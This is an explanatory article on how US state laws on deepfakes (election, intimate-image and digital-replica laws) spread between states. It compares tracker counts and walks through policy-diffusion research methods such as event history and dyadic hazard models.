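# How State Laws on AI-Generated Content Spread: Policy Diffusion and Deepfake Legislation in the United States

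## What are these laws, and what does it mean for a policy to spread?

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording created or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that it realistically shows something that never happened. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) traces the first state laws on deepfakes to California, Texas and Virginia in 2019. By July 2026, 49 states had at least one such law, according to *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (Ryan, 2026), an article from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US politics.

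Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's policy choice changes the odds that another government makes the same choice. Diffusion would produce a long run of similar laws, but so would fifty legislatures reacting separately to the same new technology. Most of the difficulty in this subject is telling these two explanations apart.

State deepfake laws vary, starting with their definitions. Several states prefer the term "synthetic media", meaning realistic but false images, audio or video made with digital tools. *Survey of deep fake and synthetic media legislation* (Wangen, 2024), a memorandum for a Wyoming legislative committee, collects the wording from six states. Colorado's definition refers to AI-generated content, while Minnesota's doesn't mention AI and covers a recording if a reasonable person would believe it and if making it depended substantially on technical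 means rather than a human impersonator. Skilled manual editing could therefore qualify in Minnesota and perhaps not in Colorado. Louisiana's definition excludes satire and anything that carries a clear disclosure throughout.

### Three families of law

An election deepfake law restricts deceptive synthetic media about candidates or elections, or requires labels on it. Labels are more common, according to *Regulating AI in Political Media*, a tracker from the law school of Washington University in St. Louis, and many of the laws apply only in a window before an election, typically 60 to 120 days. Under Texas's stricter law, a person who creates a deepfake video to injure a candidate or sway an election, and who publishes or distributes it within 30 days of the vote, commits a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine.

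Texas penalizes the person behind the video. Utah requires campaign committees, parties and others who spend campaign contributions to label such videos, and the person depicted can sue. Oregon's labelling requirement applies to anyone, and the secretary of state usually enforces it. Online platforms mostly escape liability because a federal statute shields them from claims over what their users post. California passed a law that imposed a duty on platforms, but a court struck it down in August 2025 because it conflicted with that statute. Congress has otherwise left regulation to the states. The law firm Wiley noted in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) that federal law did not yet regulate political ads of this kind.

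Intimate deepfake laws target sexually explicit synthetic media of real people or of children. Under a Minnesota law that took effect in August 2023, anyone who spreads a sexual deepfake, knowing that the person in it did not consent, commits a gross misdemeanor. The offence becomes a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison, if the offender posts the material on a website, hopes to profit from it or means to harass the victim. Victims can also sue, and a judge may add a civil penalty of up to $100,000 to their damages.

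Many legislatures began regulating AI-generated content by amending existing statutes. Virginia did so in 2019, adding to its law on the unlawful dissemination of images, while Louisiana wrote standalone statutes, according to WashU Law's *Regulating AI CSAM and Intimate Images* ("CSAM" stands for child sexual abuse material). Amendments make influence between states harder to trace, because a few words added to an older statute reveal little about where the idea came from. States also differ on whether a child in the image must be real. Arizona's law requires an actual minor, but a 2025 Texas law does not, which may put the Texas law in conflict with a 2002 Supreme Court decision on free speech. The federal Take It Down Act, also passed in 2025, requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours and leaves state laws in force.

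Digital replica laws, the third family, protect a person's voice or likeness from unauthorised AI copying. Tennessee's ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act), signed in March 2024, added the voice to the name, photograph and likeness that state law already treated as a person's property. According to the law firm Manatt's *Tennessee’s ELVIS Act Expands Publicity Rights for Individuals’ Voices*, people can be sued if they knowingly use someone's voice or likeness to advertise or raise funds, or if they publish or perform it knowing they lack permission. Under the text that the Tennessee General Assembly passed, people who distribute software are also liable if its "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness and they know that person has not authorised it.

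### Diffusion and parallel adoption

*Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research* (Gilardi 2016) argues that political scientists now agree that diffusion means a government's decisions depend systematically on other governments' earlier choices. Diffusion is therefore a process, and one of several that can result in many states having similar laws.

If Minnesota would have been just as likely to pass its election law without Texas's 2019 law, with everything else the same, then Texas's law did not influence Minnesota's decision. The two laws could still look alike because of a common shock, an event that moves many states at once, such as a notorious fake of a candidate or the arrival of cheap voice-cloning software. Diffusion can also make states less likely to act, when another state's bad experience discourages them.

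Matthews and Boehmke (2026) insist in *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy* that diffusion "demands more than parallel action". They reviewed 25 years of work in the main journal on state politics and found that 30 of the 79 articles they classified studied why states adopt policies without including any measure of influence between governments.

Shared wording is better evidence of a connection than shared timing. In 2024 both Idaho and Oregon had election laws that compared the impression a fake gives with the one "a reasonable person would have from the unaltered, original version". Two drafters are unlikely to have written that phrase independently. One state may have copied the other, but both may instead have taken the phrase from a third text, which would not be a case of one state influencing the other.

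### Four mechanisms

If one state does influence another, something must carry the influence. Matthews and Boehmke name four mechanisms that the field recognises.

*Learning* means adopting or rejecting a policy because of evidence about how it worked elsewhere. Gilardi counts evidence about whether the policy met its goals, how hard it was to run, and how much political support it had. For example, a legislator learns from California by giving up on a ban on election deepfakes and writing a labelling rule instead because a federal court blocked California's ban in October 2024.

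*Emulation*, or imitation, means copying a policy because of who has adopted it, without weighing its results. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) compare learning to avoiding a hot burner after seeing someone else touch it, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did. A small state that passed a deepfake law mainly to look as modern as California would be emulating. According to Gilardi, emulation can also show up in debates. Supporters have to justify a policy when it is new, but once it has become normal, the burden shifts to anyone who objects.

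*Competition* means adopting or avoiding a policy to gain or keep an advantage over other states. After signing the ELVIS Act, Governor Bill Lee told reporters that Tennessee employs more people in music than any other state (Fortune, 2024). The Tennessee Governor's Office valued the industry's contribution to the state economy at $5.8 billion (*PHOTOS*, 2024). A rival music state that passed its own replica law to stop artists from taking their business to Nashville would be competing. Tennessee acted first, so it was not responding to a rival's replica law, but Gilardi's definition also covers governments that act on what they expect others to do.

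*Coercion* is pressure from a higher government through law, money or threats. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), a nonpartisan research and training body for lawmakers, briefed Utah legislators on a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI models for ten years. If a state shelved a deepfake bill for fear of that proposal, that would be coercion, whether or not Congress ever passed it. Coercion fits the definition of diffusion less well than the other mechanisms do because the pressure comes from a higher government instead of another state, and Gilardi discusses it separately for that reason.

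These categories overlap in practice. Shipan and Volden acknowledge that a single restaurant smoking ban in a neighbouring city gives local politicians a lesson and a policy to copy, and also raises worries about lost business.

Model bills and partisan networks are better thought of as channels for the four mechanisms than as rival explanations, though they are sometimes presented that way. A model bill is a text that an outside organisation writes for lawmakers to introduce. If the organisation rewrites the text after a court defeat, lawmakers who use the new version benefit from learning, even if they never read the ruling. If they introduce it because respected states already have it, this is emulation. A model bill can also produce similar laws without diffusion. If an organisation sends one text to thirty capitals on the same day, thirty states may pass similar laws without any of them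 having influenced another. A partisan network is the set of ties through which officials share policies with members of their party in other states. It can also be a channel for learning, when officials warn each other about a failed law, or for emulation, when they hear that the party's leading governors have signed one.

Legislative staff are a more ordinary channel. Wangen's memorandum for Wyoming set out other states' penalties and definitions but expressly drew no conclusions about their merits, so committee members learned which states had adopted what, but little about whether it had worked. *Deepfakes in Elections*, an NCSL presentation (Underhill and Kuckuk, 2025), gave a Vermont committee a fuller account in April 2025. It mapped the adopting states, described adoption by 23 states in a few years as fast, covered the California ruling, and cautioned that research had not clearly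 shown that labels work. Vermont's law took effect in March 2026. The slides contained material for both learning and emulation, but we cannot tell from them which of it, if any, influenced a vote.

### How the research developed

The idea that states learn from one another is older than any attempt to measure it. In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to make and sell ice. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in dissent that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory" without putting the rest of the country at risk. He was defending the freedom to experiment, and did not address in that passage whether other states would learn from the results. Later writers made "laboratories of democracy" a slogan for learning between states.

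The political scientist Jack Walker took up that question in 1969. According to Baumgartner's (2006) essay on Walker's article, both titled *The Diffusion of Innovations Among the American States*, Walker got the idea while supervising student interns in Michigan's capital, where he noticed that lawmakers often asked officials whether other states offered a precedent. He then compared how early each state had adopted 88 programmes and looked for groups of neighbouring states that adopted them in a similar order.

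Gray (1973), in *Innovation in the States*, turned the idea into an equation and fitted it to twelve laws on education, welfare and civil rights. If *A* is the share of states that have already adopted a law and *L* is the largest share that ever could, then the share that adopts in the next year is

*b* × *A* × (*L* − *A*),

where *b* measures how strongly contact between adopters and non-adopters leads to new adoptions. When *A* is small there are few adopters to spread the idea, and when *A* is close to *L* there are few states left to persuade. Adoptions therefore start slowly, speed up and level off, tracing an S-shaped curve. The model fitted the data closely, but for only six of the twelve laws did it do significantly better than a simpler model without any interaction. Gray also conceded that such curves can arise whether or not adopters influence anyone. A surge of deepfake laws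 that later levels off would not, by itself, be evidence of diffusion.

It is harder to tell whether neighbouring states influence each other or adopt the same law at about the same time for their own reasons, since they tend to be similar. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, included both explanations in one model. For each year from 1964 to 1986, they estimated how likely each state without a lottery was to create one, given its finances, income, religious make-up and election calendar, and how many of its neighbours already had one. This method, event history analysis, became the field's standard tool. The number of neighbours with lotteries still mattered after Berry and Berry accounted for the other factors, but it was less clear why. Legislators might have learned from neighbouring states' lotteries, or wanted to stop their own residents from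 crossing the border to buy tickets.

Shipan and Volden tried to separate such explanations by studying antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They tested for imitation by checking whether a city followed its nearest larger neighbour, and for coercion by measuring the effect of state laws that covered the city or limited what it could pass. They found evidence for all four mechanisms. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others, and larger cities were better at learning and less likely to imitate.

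Shipan and Volden's measure of learning does not transfer easily to deepfakes. They had no direct data on how well each city's rules worked, so they measured the chance to learn about a rule by how widely it had spread across other cities in the state. They justified this by arguing that antismoking rules had succeeded and that few places had repealed them. Courts have already blocked some deepfake laws, and the evidence on labels is thin, so a growing number of adopters is a much weaker sign of learning here.

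### The legislative calendar

A legislator introduces a state bill in one chamber, where a committee can hold hearings on it, rewrite it or decline to advance it. If the full chamber passes the bill, the other chamber goes through the same steps (Nebraska has only one chamber). Both must agree on a single text before it goes to the governor to sign or veto. Most legislatures do all this in a session that opens in January and lasts a few months. A bill can move quickly. The Gospel Music Association noted that the ELVIS Act became law less than three months after its introduction.

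Short legislative sessions make adoption dates hard to interpret. A scandal in the autumn can lead to bills in dozens of states the following January, and the resulting laws will cluster in spring even if no legislature paid attention to any other. Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they had none in 2024, when many other states passed election deepfake laws. Their own laws took effect between August 2025 and January 2026, a delay that may reflect the legislative calendar rather than reluctance.

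Legislative calendars also limit what one state can learn from another. The ELVIS Act took effect on 1 July 2024, after most legislatures had finished for the year. Lawmakers elsewhere could have copied its text that spring, but they had no results to study until at least the next session. Court rulings can come sooner than evidence of a law's effects. California's ban on deceptive election content took effect on 17 September 2024, and a federal judge blocked it in October, before most legislatures convened in January.

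## Which states adopted deepfake laws, and how fast?

Virginia, Texas and California were the first states to act, in 2019. Virginia added sexual deepfakes to an existing law on "revenge porn", Texas banned deceptive election videos, and California passed one law of each kind. Election and intimate deepfake laws have spread at different speeds since then, so the table counts them separately. It shows how many states had ever passed each kind of law, even if the law later expired or a court struck it down.

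| By the end of | States with an election law | States with an intimate law |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 2 | 2 |
| 2021 | 2 | 4 |
| 2022 | 2 | 4 |
| 2023 | 5 | 9 |
| 2024 | 21 | 32 |
| 2025 | 28 | 46 |
| 2026 | 33 (to October) | 48 (to July) |

The election column counts each state's first enactment among the individual bills listed in *Tracker: State Legislation on Deepfakes in Elections* by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns for these laws. Through 2023, the intimate column follows *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* by MultiState, a government relations firm that monitors state bills. From 2024, it uses Ballotpedia's counts, from *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025), *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019 - Present* and Ryan.

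### Election laws

Texas and California passed election deepfake laws in 2019. No other state did so until May 2023, when Minnesota and Washington passed theirs. Michigan followed that November. Sixteen more states passed laws in 2024, twelve of them between March and May, followed by seven in 2025 and five in the first half of 2026. Public Citizen had recorded no further states by 21 October 2026.

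The slowdown after 2024 is less sharp than it looks, because three states had no regular session that year and could not adopt a law until 2025. Nine other states adopted their first laws in 2025 or 2026, and eight of them had already seen at least one bill fail. Louisiana's governor vetoed two bills in June 2024, and the state passed a law in 2026. Maryland's legislature let bills die in 2024 and 2025 before passing one in 2026. A state may therefore adopt a law years after its legislators first took up the idea.

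Seventeen states have never enacted an election deepfake law: Alaska, Arkansas, Connecticut, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Kansas, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, South Carolina, Virginia, West Virginia and Wyoming. Legislators have proposed one in all seventeen, and at least one chamber has passed a bill in eleven. Virginia's legislature passed two bills in 2025, but the governor vetoed both. An Alaska bill passed both chambers, but without its election deepfake provision.

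Oklahoma might regulate AI-generated campaign ads without passing a law. Its bills failed in 2024 and 2026, but the state's Ethics Commission is considering rules, according to *Will Oklahoma join more than 30 other states regulating AI in elections?* (Ramos, 2026). Anyone who tracks only bills would miss such rules.

Massachusetts and Hawaii have passed election deepfake laws that are no longer in force. A court struck down Hawaii's law. The Massachusetts law, enacted in November 2024, expired in February 2025. *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026) reports that the state's House passed two replacements in February 2026 but the Senate had not acted on them.

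Those two states account for most of the difference between published totals. Ryan counts 33 states and notes that two of the laws have lapsed. NCSL counted 31 in June 2026, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle to keep up* (2026). MultiState also counts 31 in *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, but notes that courts have delayed some of these laws, so its 31 states may not be the same as NCSL's.

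Public Citizen has changed which states it counts. *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* named Montana as the 25th state in May 2025, which is correct only if Massachusetts is included, although its law had expired three months earlier. A year later, *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* named Maryland as the 30th, which is correct only if Massachusetts and Hawaii are both excluded. Seven states adopted laws in that year, but Public Citizen's total rose by only five.

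### Intimate laws

Intimate deepfake laws also started slowly. Hawaii and Georgia followed Virginia and California in 2021, and Illinois, Louisiana, Minnesota, New York and Texas joined in 2023. The number then rose steeply. Ballotpedia counted 29 states with such laws in June 2024 (Yanora, 2024, *Ballotpedia launches Artificial Intelligence Deepfake Legislation Tracker*). The total rose from 32 to 45 between January and July 2025.

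Part of the jump between 2023 and 2024 comes from the change of source. MultiState recorded 22 states passing intimate deepfake laws in 2024. If all 22 had been new, the total would have been 31, one short of Ballotpedia's 32. But some probably were not, since California, Louisiana and Virginia passed further laws that year. Ballotpedia must therefore include some earlier adopters that MultiState leaves out. Wyoming and Maryland are probably among them, since WashU Law lists a Wyoming law that took effect in 2021 and a Maryland one from 2023. The true figure for 2023 is probably at least 11.

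By August 2026, only Ohio and New Mexico had no intimate deepfake law, according to Ballotpedia (2026). In October 2025, Public Citizen's *Tracker: State Legislation on Intimate Deepfakes* also showed Alaska and Missouri without one, so those two appear to have passed theirs in 2026. New Mexico has an election deepfake law, so Ohio is the only state missing from Ballotpedia's total of 49 with a deepfake law of any kind.

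Of the seventeen states that have never passed a law on election deepfakes, sixteen have one on intimate deepfakes. Those sixteen legislatures are willing to regulate deepfakes, so the obstacle is probably specific to elections or political speech.

Both curves have the slow start and steep middle of the S-shape that Gray described in 1973. The curve for intimate deepfake laws has levelled off because almost every state has adopted one. The curve for election deepfake laws has slowed even though a third of the states have not adopted one. This could mean that *L*, the largest share of states that could ever adopt in Gray's equation, is well below 100 per cent for election laws. The slowdown could also be temporary. Bills were still pending in New Jersey and Ohio in October 2026, and it is too early to tell which explanation is right.

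Legislators have kept passing deepfake laws even as fewer states pass their first one. They enacted 58 in 2026 by late July, compared with 64 by the same point in 2025. Many of these laws extend or amend existing ones. Ballotpedia counted 42 new laws on sexually explicit deepfakes in the first half of 2025, but only 13 states were passing their first such law. A study that records only first adoptions would therefore leave out at least 29 of the 42.

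### How many bills fail

Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo analysed 319 deepfake bills proposed between 2019 and 2024. Forty-eight states had introduced or enacted at least one, and the number of bills surged in 2024. Most addressed political or sexually explicit content, and the researchers describe the states' overall approach as fragmented.

Yanora gives larger numbers for the same surge. Legislators introduced an average of 28 bills a year from 2019 to 2023 and then 294 in the first half of 2024. That comes to about 434 bills, over a hundred more than Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo found in a slightly longer period.

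Most deepfake bills fail, but they become law more often than other AI bills. In *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025), MultiState counted 301 deepfake bills that year, of which 68, or 23 per cent, became law. Fewer than 11 per cent of all 1,080 AI bills became law, and the rate for those not about deepfakes was at most about one in fifteen. Ballotpedia's figures for 2025 are similar, with 64 laws by 10 July from 335 bills introduced or carried over, or 19 per cent.

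The enactment rate seems to be lower for election bills. NCSL (2024) reported in September that legislators had introduced over 100 bills on AI and political messaging that year and enacted 14.

CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law*, a University of Denver analysis, offers one explanation for the high success rate. Legislators already know how to write a bill that identifies a victim, defines a harmful act, attaches a penalty and refers to the existing criminal code, and intimate deepfake bills fit that pattern well. Broader bills that need new regulatory systems tend to stall. This explanation is plausible, but the analysis doesn't formally test it, and CAID's data have serious gaps.

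### Digital replica laws

Digital replica laws have spread more slowly. Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act in March 2024, and *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) mentions laws on digital replicas of performers among those California pursued that year. In 2025, legislators in 22 states considered replica bills, and MultiState found that Arkansas, Montana, Pennsylvania and Utah enacted them, bringing the total to at least six states by the autumn. By comparison, legislators in all 50 states introduced a sexual deepfake bill in 2025, according to MultiState's preview of the 2026 sessions.

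More than six states probably have digital replica laws, though the count depends heavily on what qualifies. Many states already let people sue over commercial use of their name or face, and a small amendment to one of those laws may or may not count as a new law. The categories also overlap, so MultiState counts Pennsylvania's SB 649 as a digital replica law, while Public Citizen counts it as an election deepfake law.

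### Why the trackers disagree

Some counts of state deepfake laws differ because they cover different kinds of laws. In January 2026, Ballotpedia counted 46 states with a law on sexually explicit deepfakes. The same month, *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (Davis, 2026) cited a MultiState count of 28. Both can be right, because MultiState's count covers only bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, while Ballotpedia's also includes laws that protect adults.

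In *Two-Thirds of States Enact Bills Protecting Public from Deepfake Porn*, Public Citizen counted two-thirds of states as protecting everyone and four more as protecting only minors.

Some states have banned "computer-generated" child sexual abuse images since the 1990s, but Ballotpedia leaves out any such law from before 2019. The cutoff is sensible, but it can make a state with a broad older law look like a late adopter when it had less need for a new one.

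Other disagreements are plain errors. As of April 2026, CAID reported that Indiana, Maine and Michigan had never introduced a deepfake bill. But according to Public Citizen's trackers, all three had enacted laws on both election and intimate deepfakes. Michigan's election law dates from November 2023 and Indiana's from March 2024.

The cause is probably CAID's search method. Its software includes a bill only if it matches one of four concept tags, such as "synthetic media", and contains a core AI keyword. A bill that amends an old statute to cover "digitally altered" images may meet neither condition. Ballotpedia also starts with keyword searches, but its staff then review the bills by hand.

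The gaps in CAID's data go well beyond three states. Its breakdown by type of bill adds up to about 23 laws enacted since 2019, while Ballotpedia had counted 174 by July 2025, so CAID's enactment rate of about 8 per cent is much too low. Its yearly totals would also lead a researcher to look for the event that set off the surge in the wrong year. Among states whose sessions follow the calendar year, CAID found 59 bills in 2023 and only 42 in 2024, when Ballotpedia found a tenfold rise.

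In work published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Dawson and colleagues counted 53 bills on intimate images or child sexual abuse material and 33 on elections up to 27 June 2025, with none signed into law. That result is hard to reconcile with Ballotpedia's count two weeks later, which listed 42 laws on sexually explicit deepfakes and eight on political ones for the year.

Kentucky, South Dakota, North Dakota and Montana had all enacted election deepfake laws between March and May, so a count of zero enacted bills means that the sample either left out the successful bills or had an out-of-date record of their status. Dawson and colleagues note that organisations use different criteria for what counts as an AI bill, but that can't explain the zero. Another Brookings article, *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress*, reports that more than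 half of states have legislated on digital replicas and other deepfakes.

Journalists can introduce errors when they update someone else's total. In July 2025, Ballotpedia's *State Deepfake Laws Hit Record Pace* counted 47 states with at least one deepfake law. When Michigan's governor signed a law on intimate deepfakes that August, 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now* called Michigan the 48th. But Michigan already had a law on election deepfakes, so the total should have stayed at 47.

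Trackers can also disagree about what a law does. MultiState lists Oregon among four states that ban deceptive political deepfakes even with a label. NCSL lists only Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, and Oregon's law in fact requires a label. Trackers' figures can be out of date too. In January 2026, Ballotpedia's overview of deepfake policy still listed 18 states with intimate deepfake laws covering both adults and children, though its own report had counted 33 six months earlier.

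### What the errors do to a statistical study

Event history analysis, the method Berry and Berry used to study lotteries, typically uses a table with one row for each state in each year. A state drops out of the table after it adopts the policy. The remaining states are called the risk set because they could still adopt it.

If a researcher built such a table for election laws from CAID's data, it would omit Michigan's 2023 adoption and keep the state in the risk set for 2024, 2025 and 2026, as if it could have adopted a law in each of those years but did not. The one missing law would create several false records of non-adoption, and the model would associate Michigan's characteristics with not adopting. Only five states had election laws by the end of 2023, so the error would remove a fifth of the early adopters.

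The error would also affect Michigan's neighbours, because many studies, like Berry and Berry's, count how many neighbouring states have adopted. Ohio borders five states, and four of them (Indiana, Kentucky, Michigan and Pennsylvania) have laws on election deepfakes. Ohio still has none, which is weak evidence against influence from neighbours. If Indiana and Michigan were left out, Ohio would seem to have only two adopting neighbours, and its inaction would look much less surprising.

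Keyword searches find statutes that use current AI vocabulary but miss those that amend older laws in other words. If states that borrow from one another tend to share the newer vocabulary, a dataset built this way will overrepresent them, and state laws will look more alike than they are. Random omissions, by contrast, would mainly make real relationships look weaker and less certain.

WashU Law lists laws by the day they took effect, which can be long after a governor signed them. A Nebraska law on child sexual abuse material took effect in July 2026, but Public Citizen had already listed it as enacted by October 2025. Using effective dates would place Nebraska after states that passed laws in between, and could make it look as if Nebraska had followed them.

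Annual data are also too coarse for a policy that spread this quickly. Sixteen states passed their first election deepfake law in 2024, and a yearly table would treat Idaho, which acted in March, the same as Massachusetts, which acted in November. Public Citizen's election tracker gives the month each law was enacted, so researchers can at least recover the order.

Researchers must also decide how to treat states whose laws have lapsed. If they are studying how an idea reaches a state, they can remove Massachusetts from the risk set permanently in 2024, because its legislature had accepted the idea by then. If they are studying which states keep regulating, it makes more sense to return Massachusetts to the risk set in 2025, when its law expired and legislators had to decide again.

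## How can researchers tell whether one state influenced another?

Once researchers know which states adopted a law and when, they can compare those states with others that could have adopted it but did not. If states surrounded by adopters are more likely to act than otherwise similar states, influence between states is one possible reason. Event history analysis can quantify this difference, but explaining it is harder because quite different processes can produce the same result.

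### From a list of laws to a table of state-years

In the state-by-year table used for event history analysis, the researcher enters 0 for each year a state in the risk set did not adopt the law and 1 for the year it did. For election deepfake laws, Texas has a single row, with a 1 in 2019. Minnesota has four 0s, then a 1 in 2023. Ohio has eight 0s, one for each year from 2019 to 2026.

The table usually starts in the year of the first adoption. Berry and Berry reasoned that no state is at risk of adopting a policy until some state has seriously considered it, and that the first adoption is much easier to date than the first serious consideration. For deepfakes, both probably happened in 2019, the year of the first laws, since Ballotpedia dates the first state bills to use the word "deepfake" to that year.

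The other columns describe the state's circumstances, and their timing matters. Berry and Berry used each state's finances from the previous year, so that revenue from a new lottery could not affect the measure of financial need meant to explain its adoption. A study of deepfake laws should likewise count only the neighbours that adopted laws before the year began, because otherwise a law passed in May could appear to have influenced one passed in March of the same year.

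The hazard is the probability that a state still in the risk set adopts a law in a given year. The simplest way to estimate it is to divide the number of adoptions that year by the size of the risk set, as shown here for the election laws counted in the previous section.

| Year | States at risk | First adoptions | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 50 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 2020 to 2022 | 48 each year | 0 | 0 |
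| 2023 | 48 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 2024 | 45 | 16 | 0.36 |
| 2025 | 29 | 7 | 0.24 |
| 2026 (to October) | 22 | 5 | 0.23 |

The number of states adopting for the first time fell from seven in 2025 to five in 2026, but fewer states were left to adopt. The hazard, or the chance that a remaining state would adopt that year, therefore barely changed. This is one reason not to read the flattening adoption curve as a loss of interest.

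Ballotpedia's figures also show that intimate deepfake laws spread faster than election deepfake laws in 2025. The number of states with election laws rose from 21 to 28, so 7 of the 29 states without one adopted one that year, a proportion known as the hazard (0.24). The number with intimate deepfake laws rose from 32 to 46, so 14 of the remaining 18 states adopted one, a hazard of 0.78. Twice as many states adopted intimate deepfake laws as election laws, but the hazard was more than three times as high because fewer states still lacked one.

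These hazards depend on which states are in the risk set. If Massachusetts rejoined the set when its law expired in February 2025, the election hazard for that year would be 7 out of 30, or 0.23. The choice of states matters more for 2024, when three of the 45 states at risk had no regular session. Excluding those three raises the hazard from 0.36 to 0.38.

Seventeen states had still not adopted an election law when the records end in October 2026. Statisticians call these cases right-censored because observation stopped before the event happened. Dropping these states would discard the eight years they went without a law, and recording them as permanent refusals would assume they will never adopt one. The event history table keeps their 0s and has no entries after the records end. Left-censoring occurs when a state acted before the records begin. Intimate deepfake laws raise this problem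 because some states had older bans on computer-generated child abuse images, which Ballotpedia leaves out.

Standard models assume that every right-censored state, meaning one that has not adopted a law by the end of the study period, would adopt it eventually. That seems doubtful for election laws. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, describe an alternative called a cure model, which also estimates the probability that a state will never adopt. The name comes from medicine, where some patients never relapse. Mallinson and Jansa think cure models are most useful once adoptions have reached a true plateau, and they warn that a state the model classifies as "cured" may still adopt if its politics change.

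### The hazard model

Dividing adoptions by states at risk gives the same hazard to every state. To find out why some states are likelier to adopt than others, researchers fit an equation. A common version is

ln(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = *a* + *b*₁*t* + *b*₂*t*² + *b*₃*t*³ + *cX* + *dN* + *gS*

where the symbols have these meanings:

- *h* is the hazard for one state in one year, so *h* / (1 − *h*) is the odds that it adopts, and ln is the natural logarithm.
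- *a* is a constant that sets the starting level.
- *t* is the number of years since the first state adopted, and *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ let the hazard rise and fall over time for all states together.
- *X* is a trait of the state itself, such as its income or whether one party controls its government, and *c* is the effect of that trait. Real models include several such terms.
- *N* is the number of neighbouring states that had already adopted, and *d* is the effect of each one.
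- *S* is the number of ideologically similar states that had already adopted, and *g* is the effect of each one.

A computer finds the values of *a*, *b*₁, *b*₂, *b*₃, *c*, *d* and *g* that make the actual pattern of 0s and 1s most likely. Researchers call this a logit model because "logit" means the logarithm of the odds. Working with odds keeps the hazard between 0 and 1 no matter how many neighbours adopt.

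Suppose that a state with no adopting neighbours had the 2025 election hazard of 0.24, and that *d* were 1.0, a value invented for this example. The state's odds of adopting would be 7 to 22, or 0.32, and the logarithm of 0.32 is about −1.15. One adopting neighbour adds 1.0, giving −0.15, which converts back to odds of 0.86 and a hazard of about 0.46. One neighbour therefore nearly doubles the state's chance of adopting that year, and a second would raise it to 0.70.

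The same coefficient raises the probability of adoption less in a state that is already likely to act. For laws on intimate deepfakes, one adopting neighbour would raise the 2025 hazard from 0.78 to only 0.90. Readers comparing coefficients from two studies therefore also need to know how common adoption was in each.

In Berry and Berry's lottery study, which used a closely related equation, neighbours mattered most where politicians already had their own reasons to want a lottery. States adopted a lottery in only about 3 per cent of the study's 857 state-years. For a state in poor financial health in an election year, the predicted probability of adopting rose from 0.021 with no neighbouring states with lotteries to 0.300 with six. For a state with average finances in the year after an election, it rose from 0.001 to only 0.065.

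Time terms deserve more attention than they usually get, because the count of adopting neighbours can only grow. If the hazard is also rising for an unrelated reason, a model that handles time badly may attribute the rise to the neighbours. One remedy is to give every year its own term. Gilardi and Füglister (2008), in *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*, point out that this forces researchers to discard any year in which no state adopted a law, because that year's term predicts the outcome perfectly. Election deepfake laws have three such years. Gilardi and Füglister also cite evidence that a simple curve made from *t*, *t*² and *t*³ works as well as more elaborate ones, but a smooth curve will not easily follow a jump from 0.06 to 0.36 in a single year.

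### Studying pairs of states

A large *d* would suggest that neighbours matter, but it would not show which neighbour mattered or why. Dyadic models address this by making each row a pair of states in a given year, with one as the possible sender of a policy and the other as the possible receiver. The political scientist Craig Volden borrowed the design from international relations, where researchers use pairs of countries to study who starts wars with whom. Diffusion researchers cannot observe influence directly, as they could a war, so they record a substitute, entering 1 when the receiver adopts a policy that the sender already had.

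This design is useful because its columns can describe the sender, the receiver and the relationship between them. In his study of children's health insurance, Volden found that states were more likely to move towards the programmes of states that had succeeded, as we would expect if states learn from one another. To measure success, Gilardi and Füglister, who studied health insurance subsidies in the 26 Swiss cantons, first predicted how generous each canton's subsidy should be from its premiums, its share of recipients and its use of federal money. They then treated a canton as successful to the extent that its subsidy was more generous than predicted. They called this a first cut because it assumes that every canton wants to be generous.

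Dyadic models work poorly when the only information about a law is whether a state has one. In 2025, 29 states could have received an election deepfake law from 21 possible senders, which makes 609 pairs. Each of the seven states that adopted a law is coded 1 in all 21 of its pairs, so South Dakota, for example, appears to copy Texas, Minnesota and 19 other states equally. In total, 147 of the 609 pairs are coded 1, or 0.24, which is the same hazard as in the simpler table. The 609 rows contain no more evidence than the 29 decisions behind them, and a researcher who treated them as independent would be far too confident in the results. Gilardi and Füglister suggest correcting for this by grouping the rows by receiver.

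A worse error is to include senders that have no law. No state can copy a law that does not exist, so these rows can only contain 0s. As a result, any trait common among early adopters will seem to attract imitators. If the early adopters were mostly large states, for example, states would appear to copy large states. Boehmke's *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* uses algebra and simulated data to show that later adopters can seem to emulate earlier ones even when every state acts independently. His remedy is to keep only the pairs in which the receiver had something to copy. The 609 pairs above all meet this condition.

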